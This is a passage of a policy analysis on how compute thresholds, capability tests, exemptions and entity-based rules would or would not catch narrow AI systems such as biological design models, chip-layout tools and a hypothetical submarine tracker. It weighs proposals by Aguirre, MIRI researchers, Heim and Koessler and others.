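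Biosecurity experts worry that someone could use biological design tools to make a disease worse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* mentions tools that predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system. Vaccine designers need the same predictions. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse suspicious requests, but not a model that only takes in and produces DNA sequences, because it receives no requests. Still, Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked, and turning a design into an organism takes laboratory skill that most people lack.

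### A lower threshold for biological data

The 2023 order (GovInfo) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model performed in adversarial tests. The order didn't ban or license anything, and both thresholds were temporary, applying until the Commerce Secretary defined better technical conditions.

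President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, which had used about 22 times the order's computation threshold for biological models. Even if the order had stayed in force, the institute might not have had to report Evo 2, because the reporting duty applied to "companies" and the institute is a non-profit. A neighbouring rule on large computing clusters also named individuals and other organisations, so a lawyer could have argued that the choice of "companies" alone was deliberate. The wording matters beyond Evo 2 because universities produce the vast majority of published biological models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026).

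No federal or state measure has replaced the biological threshold. A May 2025 executive order on the safety of biological research called for changes to how DNA orders are screened, but it set no trigger for AI design tools. Federal policy on risky biological research doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026). Executive Order 14409, issued later, continues a mostly voluntary approach and focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The state laws cover only models that produce a wide range of outputs, so they exclude a model that produces only DNA sequences.

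*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines and found none with an enforceable trigger that applies to an AI-generated protein design before somebody makes the physical material. The paper came out of a hackathon, covers only protein engineering and had no independent legal review, but its conclusion fits the other evidence.

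### Which models crossed the line

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* made the first count soon after the order. Its researchers collected nearly a hundred models and estimated training computation where they could. Only one of those trained mainly on biological data was above 10²³ FLOP. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, which the usual rule puts at

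6 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap made the model, so an American reporting rule would have had little authority over them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

Computation for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, and at that rate the successors of those dozen models would all have crossed the line in about a year. But a later analysis by Epoch AI found that growth had slowed, to about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialised ones like AlphaFold. A model at a tenth of the line then takes

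ln(10) / ln(3.7) ≈ 1.8 years

to reach it, or nearly three years at the slower rate. The analysis had compute estimates for only 163 of its 361 models. Epoch's 2026 database is much larger, with 1,196 models, but has estimates for an even smaller share and gives no new count above the line. The largest biological training runs it lists are still around 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table shows how the order would have treated some well-known models. The AlphaFold figure is an upper limit because it assumes 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips ran at full speed for all 11 days of training.

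| Model | Training computation | Would the order have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | No, at least 13 times too small |
| ESM-2, largest version (proteins) | Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Galactica (scientific text, some biology) | Over 10²³ FLOP | Probably not, since most of its data was text |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Large enough, but Chinese |
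| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | About 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Large enough, but made by a non-profit and released after the revocation |

ESM3 is the clearest case of a model the order covered, because EvolutionaryScale, an American company, announced it in June 2024 while the order was in force. But the order covered the largest version, which the company kept on its own servers and could still monitor and withdraw. It missed the version that anyone can download, which EvolutionaryScale can't monitor or withdraw. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and would have needed about 12 trillion tokens to reach the order's threshold, more than Evo 2 used.

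### How many tools are dangerous

Counting the models above a compute threshold can't show whether they were the ones to worry about. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to assess that separately in their 2025 Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 that covered a wide range of tasks and designs. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

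Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were rated Red, meaning the researchers recommended action. Another 15 were Amber, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Chan and colleagues add that 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open component.

The 23% is a share of the leading tools that the researchers picked for close study, and the share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. Availability also counts towards the score, so the number of open tools among the Red ones partly reflects the method. The index found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility, which is better evidence that developers weren't holding back the riskier tools.

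Epoch's 2026 survey looked for safeguards more broadly. Its researchers searched three academic databases, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language-model software to filter them and extract the details. They reviewed 72 notable models by hand, along with every safeguard the software found. Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, or 1.4% excluding the leading general language models. About 23% had openly available weights. The hand check would remove false reports of safeguards but wouldn't find ones the software had missed, so 1.4% may be slightly low. Many of the models without safeguards don't need them.

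The index doesn't publish the names of its 57 tools, presumably to avoid advertising the dangerous ones, so outsiders can't check how many of the 13 Red tools used more than 10²³ FLOP. Probably most of them didn't. Zakaria says that many biological tools need only modest computation, and most models in Epoch's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion letters to reach 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as many as Evo 2 trained on.

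Fine-tuning increases the number of models that compute thresholds miss. About one in five of the models in Epoch's database started from an existing model, most often ESM-2, which has 58 descendants in the database. A threshold that misses ESM-2 will also miss nearly all of its descendants, since fine-tuning usually adds little computation.

Epoch noticed at the time that the order's wording left another gap. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could learn from all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences then in public databases, and its training data would still be mostly text. The biological threshold wouldn't cover it because it wasn't trained "primarily" on biological sequences, and it would use too little compute to reach the general threshold. Yet it might match a smaller, purely biological model that had to be reported. The biological threshold would also miss models that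 design drugs from chemical structures, because they don't train mainly on biological sequences.

The threshold would also have caught harmless models. Suppose a seed company trained a model with 10 billion parameters on two trillion letters of crop DNA, to breed wheat that survives drought. Training would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the company would have to report the model, while the developer of a small model of how viruses evade immunity would not. Missing the virus model is the more serious error, since the seed company would face only a bearable amount of testing and paperwork.

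Raising the compute threshold wouldn't have helped. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy proposal, recommended that regulators start with a narrow set of advanced biological models, including those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest biological training runs in Epoch's database would have to be a hundred times larger to reach that threshold. Epoch doubts that computation is the main limit on what these models can do, and puts more weight on the quantity and quality of data.

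### Other ways to control the tools

Some developers remove hazardous data before training. The Arc Institute and its partners left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, and EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for its open version of ESM3. Later work found that removing data offers only weak protection on its own once a model's weights are public, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

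A developer that keeps a model's weights private can control who uses it. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework for managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk, vary access by user and check that users are legitimate. Bengio and colleagues note that Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, to selected researchers. In August 2026 RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets as part of a nine-measure plan, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Chan and colleagues consider access the most consequential control, because a developer can monitor a model or cut off a user only while it still runs the model. But the field is used to sharing and has been late to adopt managed access. In Epoch's database, fewer than 4% of models are available only through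 a controlled interface.

DNA screening happens later and doesn't depend on which model, if any, produced the design. A researcher who wants to test a new gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA. The company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. The 2023 executive order told agencies to require the scientists they fund to buy from suppliers that screen, and the May 2025 executive order called for stronger enforcement and a plan for work done without federal money (Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*).

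Congress may go further. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A group that included AI companies and biotechnology developers also urged Congress to cover the machines that make DNA. Researchers have shown that AI-designed sequences can get past older screening software. Updates have improved detection a good deal, but suppliers will have to keep updating.

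AI companies have mostly settled on a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that members' policies shared one core test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum prefers capability thresholds for much the same reasons as Koessler and colleagues, and it advises companies to combine several kinds of test because no single result is likely to be conclusive.

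That threshold suits chatbots, which can explain things to a beginner. A beginner would hardly know what to do with the output of Evo 2, which comes without explanation. Design tools mainly help experts. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people, though several companies had levels for experts too. The distinction may matter less now that general models can run the specialised tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects biologists to send their questions to AI agents that use a suite of narrow tools and explain the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), also from the Forum, covers such combinations.

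### What carries over to chips and algorithms

A regulator could copy the order's method for chip design by naming a type of training data and setting a lower line for it. Chip layouts are about as easy to define in law as DNA sequences. The difficulty is the number. AlphaChip's 2021 version used at most 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a line at 10²³ would miss it by a factor of more than 200. If the line were 10²⁰, one H100 chip running at the speed in the European Commission's example would cross it in

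10²⁰ / (4.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 204,000 seconds

or about 57 hours. Many student projects would have to report, and the rule would in effect cover every serious model trained on chip layouts, whatever its size.

Algorithm search has no distinctive type of training data that a threshold could name. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which was trained on broad data, so wording that covers only models trained "primarily" on one type of data would exclude AlphaEvolve, as it excluded Galactica.

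Chips have a physical checkpoint, since every advanced design has to go through one of a few factories. But a DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of known hazards, and no such list exists for chips. Every customer wants a faster chip, so speed alone wouldn't mark a design as dangerous. The factory could report who was ordering unusual quantities, but it couldn't tell from the layout whether the design would upset the balance of power. A better algorithm has no such checkpoint, because its owner can run it immediately on computers it already has.

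The advice on openness also reverses for tools that give strategic leverage. Biosecurity experts want to keep dangerous tools away from most people because one malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster. Strategic leverage is dangerous when only one company or state has the tool, and publishing it would shrink that lead. Managed access to a chip-design system, for example, would protect its owner's advantage.

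The risk index is probably the most useful model for other fields, because it rates tools by what they can do, regardless of how much computation went into them. A similar panel could list the leading systems for chip design and algorithm search, shortlist the strongest, and score each on how far ahead it puts its owner. It would have to lower a tool's score for being open, whereas the biological index raises it. The panel would also need better sources, because a company with a decisive chip tool would have strong reasons not to publish a paper about it. Nearly four-fifths of the tools in the biological index came from published literature, and Epoch admits that it has little insight into the models that drug companies build for themselves.

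## Deciding whether narrow systems should be exempt

The 2023 threshold for biological models would have caught some harmless tools and missed some dangerous ones. A wider threshold for narrow systems could repeat that mistake in many more fields, so some people would exempt most narrow systems. Two of the most detailed plans for strict limits on general AI take roughly this approach. Their exemptions make sense if the concern is losing control of AI, but they would leave a system that tracks submarines almost unregulated.

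### The case for an exemption

People who fear losing control of AI worry about systems that can act on their own in many fields. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that a top chess program may make moves nobody can predict, but it won't do anything except play chess. Similarly, AlphaChip may put a memory block somewhere surprising, but it can't copy itself to another computer or mislead an engineer, and getting better at layout wouldn't change that.

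Narrow systems also provide much of what people want from AI. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them built for one job such as reading a scan. Aguirre thinks people might lose surprisingly little by giving up smarter-than-human general AI. In his view, scientists with good tools could do most of the same work, though cures would take longer.

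The third argument is political, since a ban that might cover ordinary tools can turn their users against it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The first criterion doesn't specify whether a system must exceed people at everything or at just one task, and AlphaFold already exceeds them at one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A clear exemption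 for narrow systems would weaken that objection, at least for systems like AlphaFold.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would regulate a system according to how many of three properties it has. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including some its developer never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

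| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No duties | No duties |
| 1 | Strong in one | No duties | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case with guarantees, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
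| 4 | Any model above the compute caps | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second (roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips) for running it. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second when running. AlphaFold is one of Aguirre's examples of strong intelligence without generality, so it would be in tier 1.

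Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody had been careless. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system is narrow, meaning that it was designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A government agency, or an auditor it has accredited, would have to approve the claim. AlphaChip clearly fits the definition. GPT-4b micro would be harder to judge, because OpenAI made it from a small general model.

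Aguirre also suggests that an expert virology system should probably be placed in a higher tier rather than exempted, even if it is narrow and takes no actions itself.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely mainly on computation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The limits are far lower than Aguirre's:

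- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** training is illegal, as is more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the coalition's technical body must have access to the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** a developer needs no approval. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this much training in about a week.

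These limits apply to both narrow and general models, so Evo 2, at more than twice the upper limit, would have needed an exemption. The technical body could grant one for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or anything else its director-general considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto it. There would be no fixed test of narrowness.

The draft also restricts some research regardless of scale. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is unrestricted if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, and a division of the technical body would decide doubtful cases. The draft restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and make a secret data centre easier to hide.

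Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether an AI project is benign or dangerous. A mistake could be serious because, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, states could carry out targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. A data centre training a secret but narrow military system might look much like one of those facilities from outside.

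The exemptions have not yet brought the draft much support. In the version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still found no political will for such an agreement.

### What the exemptions miss

Aguirre and Scher et al. both want people to stay in control of AI. But strategic leverage comes from people using AI that they control, and a perfectly obedient tool gives its owner the most leverage. Aguirre even expects secure, trustworthy AI tools to be a source of national power. Scher et al. list AI that undermines deterrence among the dangers, but think humanity could probably survive it. Ranking it below extinction is reasonable for anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, but is little help to a regulator worried about the balance of power.

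Strict limits on general AI could also push money and talent into exempt tools. Aguirre expects companies to respond to the caps by making smaller systems better and more specialised, and a state could do the same in its weapons programmes. The movement of people may matter more than freed computation, because few narrow projects are short of computation, even though one training run at Aguirre's cap would use enough for 100,000 runs at the draft agreement's approval line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If an agreement ended much of their work, armed forces would be obvious employers. The draft's commentary cites a possible remedy, a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

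A developer could also divide a general ability among several narrow systems. For example, a defence ministry could train 20 models, one for satellite pictures, one for sonar, one for supply routes and so on, and write a simple program that sends each question to the right model. The whole system would be nearly general, even though no single model was. Aguirre, however, recommends building capable systems from limited parts because people can monitor them more easily.

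Aguirre's method counts all the computation that contributed to an answer, which removes some of the incentive to split. If each of the 20 models took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and an answer drew on all of them, the total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be above the reporting line. If a general model wrote and trained a narrow one, the method would also count the general model's own training, unless a person had made a significant change along the way.

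The draft agreement sets its limits for each training run, so 20 runs of just under 10²² FLOP would need no approval, although a single run of the same total size would. But what one model learns in its field doesn't carry over to the other 19. Splitting therefore works best for a list of distinct tasks, which is often what an army wants.

### A chip-design tool and a submarine tracker

| Argument | Chip-design tool | Submarine tracker |
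|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools lack broad agency | True; it only lays out circuits | True if it only reports positions, less so if it steers drones |
| They deliver AI's benefits | True; better chips help nearly everyone | Mostly false; civilian uses are few |
| An exemption makes limits on general AI easier to accept | True; chip companies would fight the limits otherwise | True; armed forces would fight them too |
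| The exemption addresses the wrong danger | True, but the leverage measured so far is small | True, and a tracker that worked could threaten a nuclear deterrent |
| Resources would move into exempt tools | Likely, but companies already spend heavily here | Likely, especially in a state that feels behind |
| Developers can split a general ability | Little reason to | Easy; separate models could track submarines, trucks and silos |

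The last row matters because an assessor who looked at the three trackers separately might pass each one. A model that tracks only submarines, for example, leaves an enemy's land missiles in place.

Specialists dispute whether AlphaChip matches human experts. Aguirre's tiers would put it in tier 1 if it does and tier 0 if it doesn't, and its owner would have few duties either way. The draft agreement would let Google train AlphaChip without approval, since the 2021 version used at most 1/23 of the computation that would require it. But the agreement would restrict Google from using AlphaChip to design better TPUs. MIRI wants that rule for verification, though it would also limit the leverage a chip tool could give.

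A tracker that only reported submarines' positions would also be in tier 1. If it sent drones after them without human direction, it would be strong in autonomy as well and move to tier 2, which requires registration, a safety case and audits. But the authority approving it would belong to the government that wanted it.

The draft agreement does not restrict research on specific applications, and it allows less intrusive inspection of data centres that matter for national security, but its compute limits would be more of an obstacle. To train a tracker with more than 10²² FLOP, the US Navy would have to give the technical body access to its sonar data and get a Chinese inspector's written approval. The Navy would surely choose a smaller model instead. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters could train on 1.6 trillion tokens without needing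 approval.

The exemption is therefore much easier to defend for the chip tool than for the tracker. A rule could separate the two by exempting narrow systems by default and naming the few fields where the exemption doesn't apply, as Aguirre does with virology.

### The cost of including narrow systems

Without an exemption or a minimum size, nearly everyone who trains a model would have duties. Scher and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025.

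A rule limited to biology, chip design and military sensing would still affect thousands of organisations. China alone had about 3,600 chip-design companies in 2024. If chip design and sensing each had as many tools as the biological risk index found, which is only a guess, and the same shares needed close study and action, a regulator would have

3 × 1,131 ≈ 3,400 tools to find

3 × 57 ≈ 170 to assess closely

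3 × 13 ≈ 40 whose developers would face serious duties

Forty is a bearable number. Finding the 3,400 would be harder, since the most valuable ones might be secret.

A careless rule would do the most harm in medicine. American regulators already check AI medical devices for safety and effectiveness, and reviewers looking for strategic leverage would find none in a program that reads mammograms. Under the draft agreement, a hospital group that used more than 10²² FLOP to train a model on patient records would have to give inspectors supervised access to those records. The technical body would log that access and guard against copying, but many hospitals would still be reluctant to open their records.

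Weather models are close to the approval line. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each capable of at most 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed that comes to

32 × 28 × 86,400 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

which is twice the approval line. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, GraphCast would be just under it. Its training data are public, so inspectors would learn no secrets, and the main cost would be the wait for two governments to approve a weather model.

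In engineering, the delay from a review could easily be longer than the lead a tool provides. A review that held up a chip for a month would set its owner back by three times the ten-day lead that AlphaChip's 2021 power saving might have given. Checking individual engineers would also be expensive. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at ten large chip and hardware companies, though only a small share do the core technical work. They suggest that monitoring the manufacturers would be cheaper.

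### Doubts about the whole worry

Some critics think governments shouldn't plan around AI-driven military advantage at all. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims of such an advantage are unsubstantiated. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, partly because AI is a way to automate tasks or support decisions rather than a weapon. They also argue that talk of an arms race with China pushes the US military to adopt unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit, so rushing may weaken the United States.

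The published gains from narrow systems give this view some support, since those from AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each amounted to days of lead. The view is harder to defend for hacking now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical, but Astra is a general model, so its rating is weak evidence that narrow systems deserve the same concern.

Khlaaf and West, however, would not exempt military AI. They want it to meet the kind of safety standards that already apply to other defence equipment. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis and held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. By that principle, neither a private auditor nor an international director-general should have the final say on an exemption.

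Safety standards of this kind would test whether a submarine tracker gives false alarms, which matters a great deal if a commander might act on one. But a tracker that worked perfectly would pass, regardless of how much strategic leverage it gave.

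## Choosing a threshold that catches narrow systems

A regulator who exempts most narrow systems still needs a way to find the few that give their owners a long lead. Researchers and companies have suggested six kinds of threshold that might do this, and they are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases. Three are AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve and Evo 2. In the fourth, which is hypothetical, a start-up has secretly used 10²¹ FLOP to train a small model that doubles the performance per watt of the chips it designs.

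Those chips would give their owner a six-month lead if they filled every data centre it ran and frontier computing grew fourfold a year, or a 3.6-month lead if computing grew tenfold. That lead is far from decisive, but it is much larger than any published narrow system has delivered, and a government would want to know about it. The measured gains from AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve amount to a lead of days. Evo 2 gives its makers hardly any lead, because anyone can download it. A good threshold for leverage would therefore catch the secret system and not the other three, though a biosecurity rule might still cover Evo 2.

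### Lower compute lines for named fields

The American order of 2023 set a compute threshold for biology, and a regulator could do the same for other fields. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the best general case for measuring computation. A developer can calculate the figure cheaply before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so most of the duties fall on organisations that can afford them. Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

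*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They say compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, but all three correlations are loose. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. They think compute is a good enough indicator to start an inquiry, provided it doesn't settle the result.

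They are much less confident about narrow systems. Before setting a compute threshold in a field, they would want evidence that more training reliably makes that field's models more capable, and that not too many people could reach the threshold. They are unsure whether biology qualifies. Chip layout probably doesn't, since Cadence's placer usually produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip while using far less processor time. Also, anyone with about $150 to rent a chip could cross a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP, which is low enough to include AlphaChip.

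A common defence of compute thresholds fails for chip tools, because nobody has shown that the most advanced chip tools are those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends using compute to identify the most advanced models because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most of it.

A training line also ignores the computation a system uses once it is running. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for language models, counted in powers of ten:

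effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computation in use

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord warns that many techniques stop improving well before a 10,000-fold increase. But extra computation helps most on problems whose answers can be checked, such as the mathematics and programming problems AlphaEvolve works on. If AlphaEvolve tested 5,000 programs at 100 H100-hours each, the tests would use about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, none of which would count towards the European or American thresholds.

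Ord suggests that regulators could keep the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and lower it to, say, 10²⁴ for those whose later training lets them make good use of long runs. This would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Counting the computation used to run models would be harder still, because a regulator would have to track how people used each one.

Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by using distillation or fine-tuning, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many such criticisms but explains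 that lawmakers still use compute because it lets them identify potentially dangerous systems easily and in advance. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time. A regulator could tie such a threshold to the largest model in a field, but in a secretive field it wouldn't know which model that was.

### Capability thresholds for each field

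A capability threshold for chip design is probably too low if it applies once a system beats the best human teams. AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on some measures in 2021, but the power it saved was equivalent to a lead of ten days at most. Rivals also have design software, so the better comparison is with the best tool on sale. A threshold of 1.5 times the performance per watt achieved with that tool would correspond to a lead of about three and a half months at fourfold annual growth.

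To measure this, a tester could give two teams the same specification, manufacturing process and number of weeks. One team would use the new system and the other the best commercial software, and an independent engineer would run the same checks of speed, power and area on both finished designs. Scoring the layouts early would be cheaper, but an early score can be a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality, as AlphaChip's reward was.

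Existing chip-design benchmarks fall far short of this test. The standard Verilog exercises are small pieces of logic. Nvidia researchers released a harder set in 2025, Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, with 783 tasks that include finding bugs and writing tests. But it mainly grades whether code works, and a working circuit can still be slower than a competitor's. Cheng and colleagues' nine layout cases are closer because they compare the quality of finished blocks. But they cover only layout, and the designs are public, so anyone can tune a program to them.

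Heim and Koessler point out that testers have trouble proving that a model lacks an ability, partly because a slight change in a prompt can change the answer a lot. Narrow systems should be easier to test. AlphaChip, for example, takes a netlist and returns a layout, so testers don't have to find the right wording.

A bigger problem is that evaluations can't account for every risk, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects them as the main trigger for rules on general AI. For narrow systems, someone would have to write a separate test for each field and choose carefully what to compare the system against. AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of one of Klarna's models, which would put it over a threshold of 1.5, but its gains on Google's well-tuned code were much smaller. A proper chip trial could also occupy two design teams for months, so no regulator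 could run one on every promising tool.

### Outcome thresholds for pace and lead

The companies' levels for automated AI research already track the pace of progress. A threshold on the size of a developer's lead would be closer to what a regulator cares about. Each large developer could confidentially report a few figures, such as the performance per watt of its best chips and its training efficiency, and the regulator would convert the gap between the best and second-best figures into months.

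If the threshold were six months of growth in frontier computing, the secret system, which doubles performance, would just qualify if that growth were fourfold a year. If growth were tenfold a year, the system would have to multiply performance by √10, or about 3.2. The regulator would therefore have to fix a growth rate in advance, or a company could dispute the figure whenever its system came near the threshold.

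The lead also takes time to appear. Suppose the owner of the secret system replaces a quarter of its chips every six months, and its total computing otherwise keeps pace with the frontier. If frontier computing grows fourfold a year, the owner would be 1.9 months ahead six months after the first new chips arrive, 3.5 months ahead after a year, and six months ahead only after two years.

A lead threshold could also give false alarms. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States unilaterally stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. A six-month threshold that included general models might therefore already apply to the leading American companies, even if they had no narrow system. Companies also have reasons to keep such figures private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that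 publishing the company's measurements gives its competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

### Risk thresholds and shifts in power

Koessler and colleagues would ideally set limits on risk itself, as a probability of a given harm. A shift in power can be put in those terms, but the result is very uncertain. Suppose the harm is a major war, and an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the secret system gives its owner a lasting lead, a 5% chance that such a lead becomes military superiority, and a 2% chance that the superiority leads to war. The risk is then

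0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. All three inputs are invented. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere between about 1 in 370 and 1 in 270,000, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would settle very little. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against a long record of flights and crashes. Nobody has such a record for AI and wars.

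People also disagree about whether a shift in power is a harm. American officials might count a six-month American lead in chips as a benefit and the same lead held by China as a danger. An assessor can avoid some of this disagreement by counting only outcomes that nearly everyone fears, such as war or a coup, but each estimate then depends on a longer chain of guesses.

Heim and Koessler say risk estimates are the ideal measure for deciding on safeguards but are still highly immature. For strategic leverage, a panel could use such estimates to help set the level of a simpler threshold. For example, if the panel thought that leads of under three months hardly ever resulted in coercion, it could exempt them.

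### Duties on companies instead of models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Duties would begin when a company's spending on AI research and development reaches a threshold, for example $1 billion a year. The regulator could then look at the company's activities as a whole, including its internal tools and security.

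A trigger based on how much a company spends is the most direct way to close the gap that lets Google leave AlphaChip out of its safety reports. A company couldn't avoid the trigger by training a smaller model, and the rule would be easy to enforce because few companies spend enough to be covered. A false alarm such as AlphaChip would add little work, since Google would only have to write a few more pages.

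The start-up with the secret system would fall below the threshold while it stayed small. But to turn its designs into a lead in frontier computing, someone would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that buyer would probably be above the threshold. The regulator might then question a customer who knows how fast the chips are but nothing about the tool that designed them.

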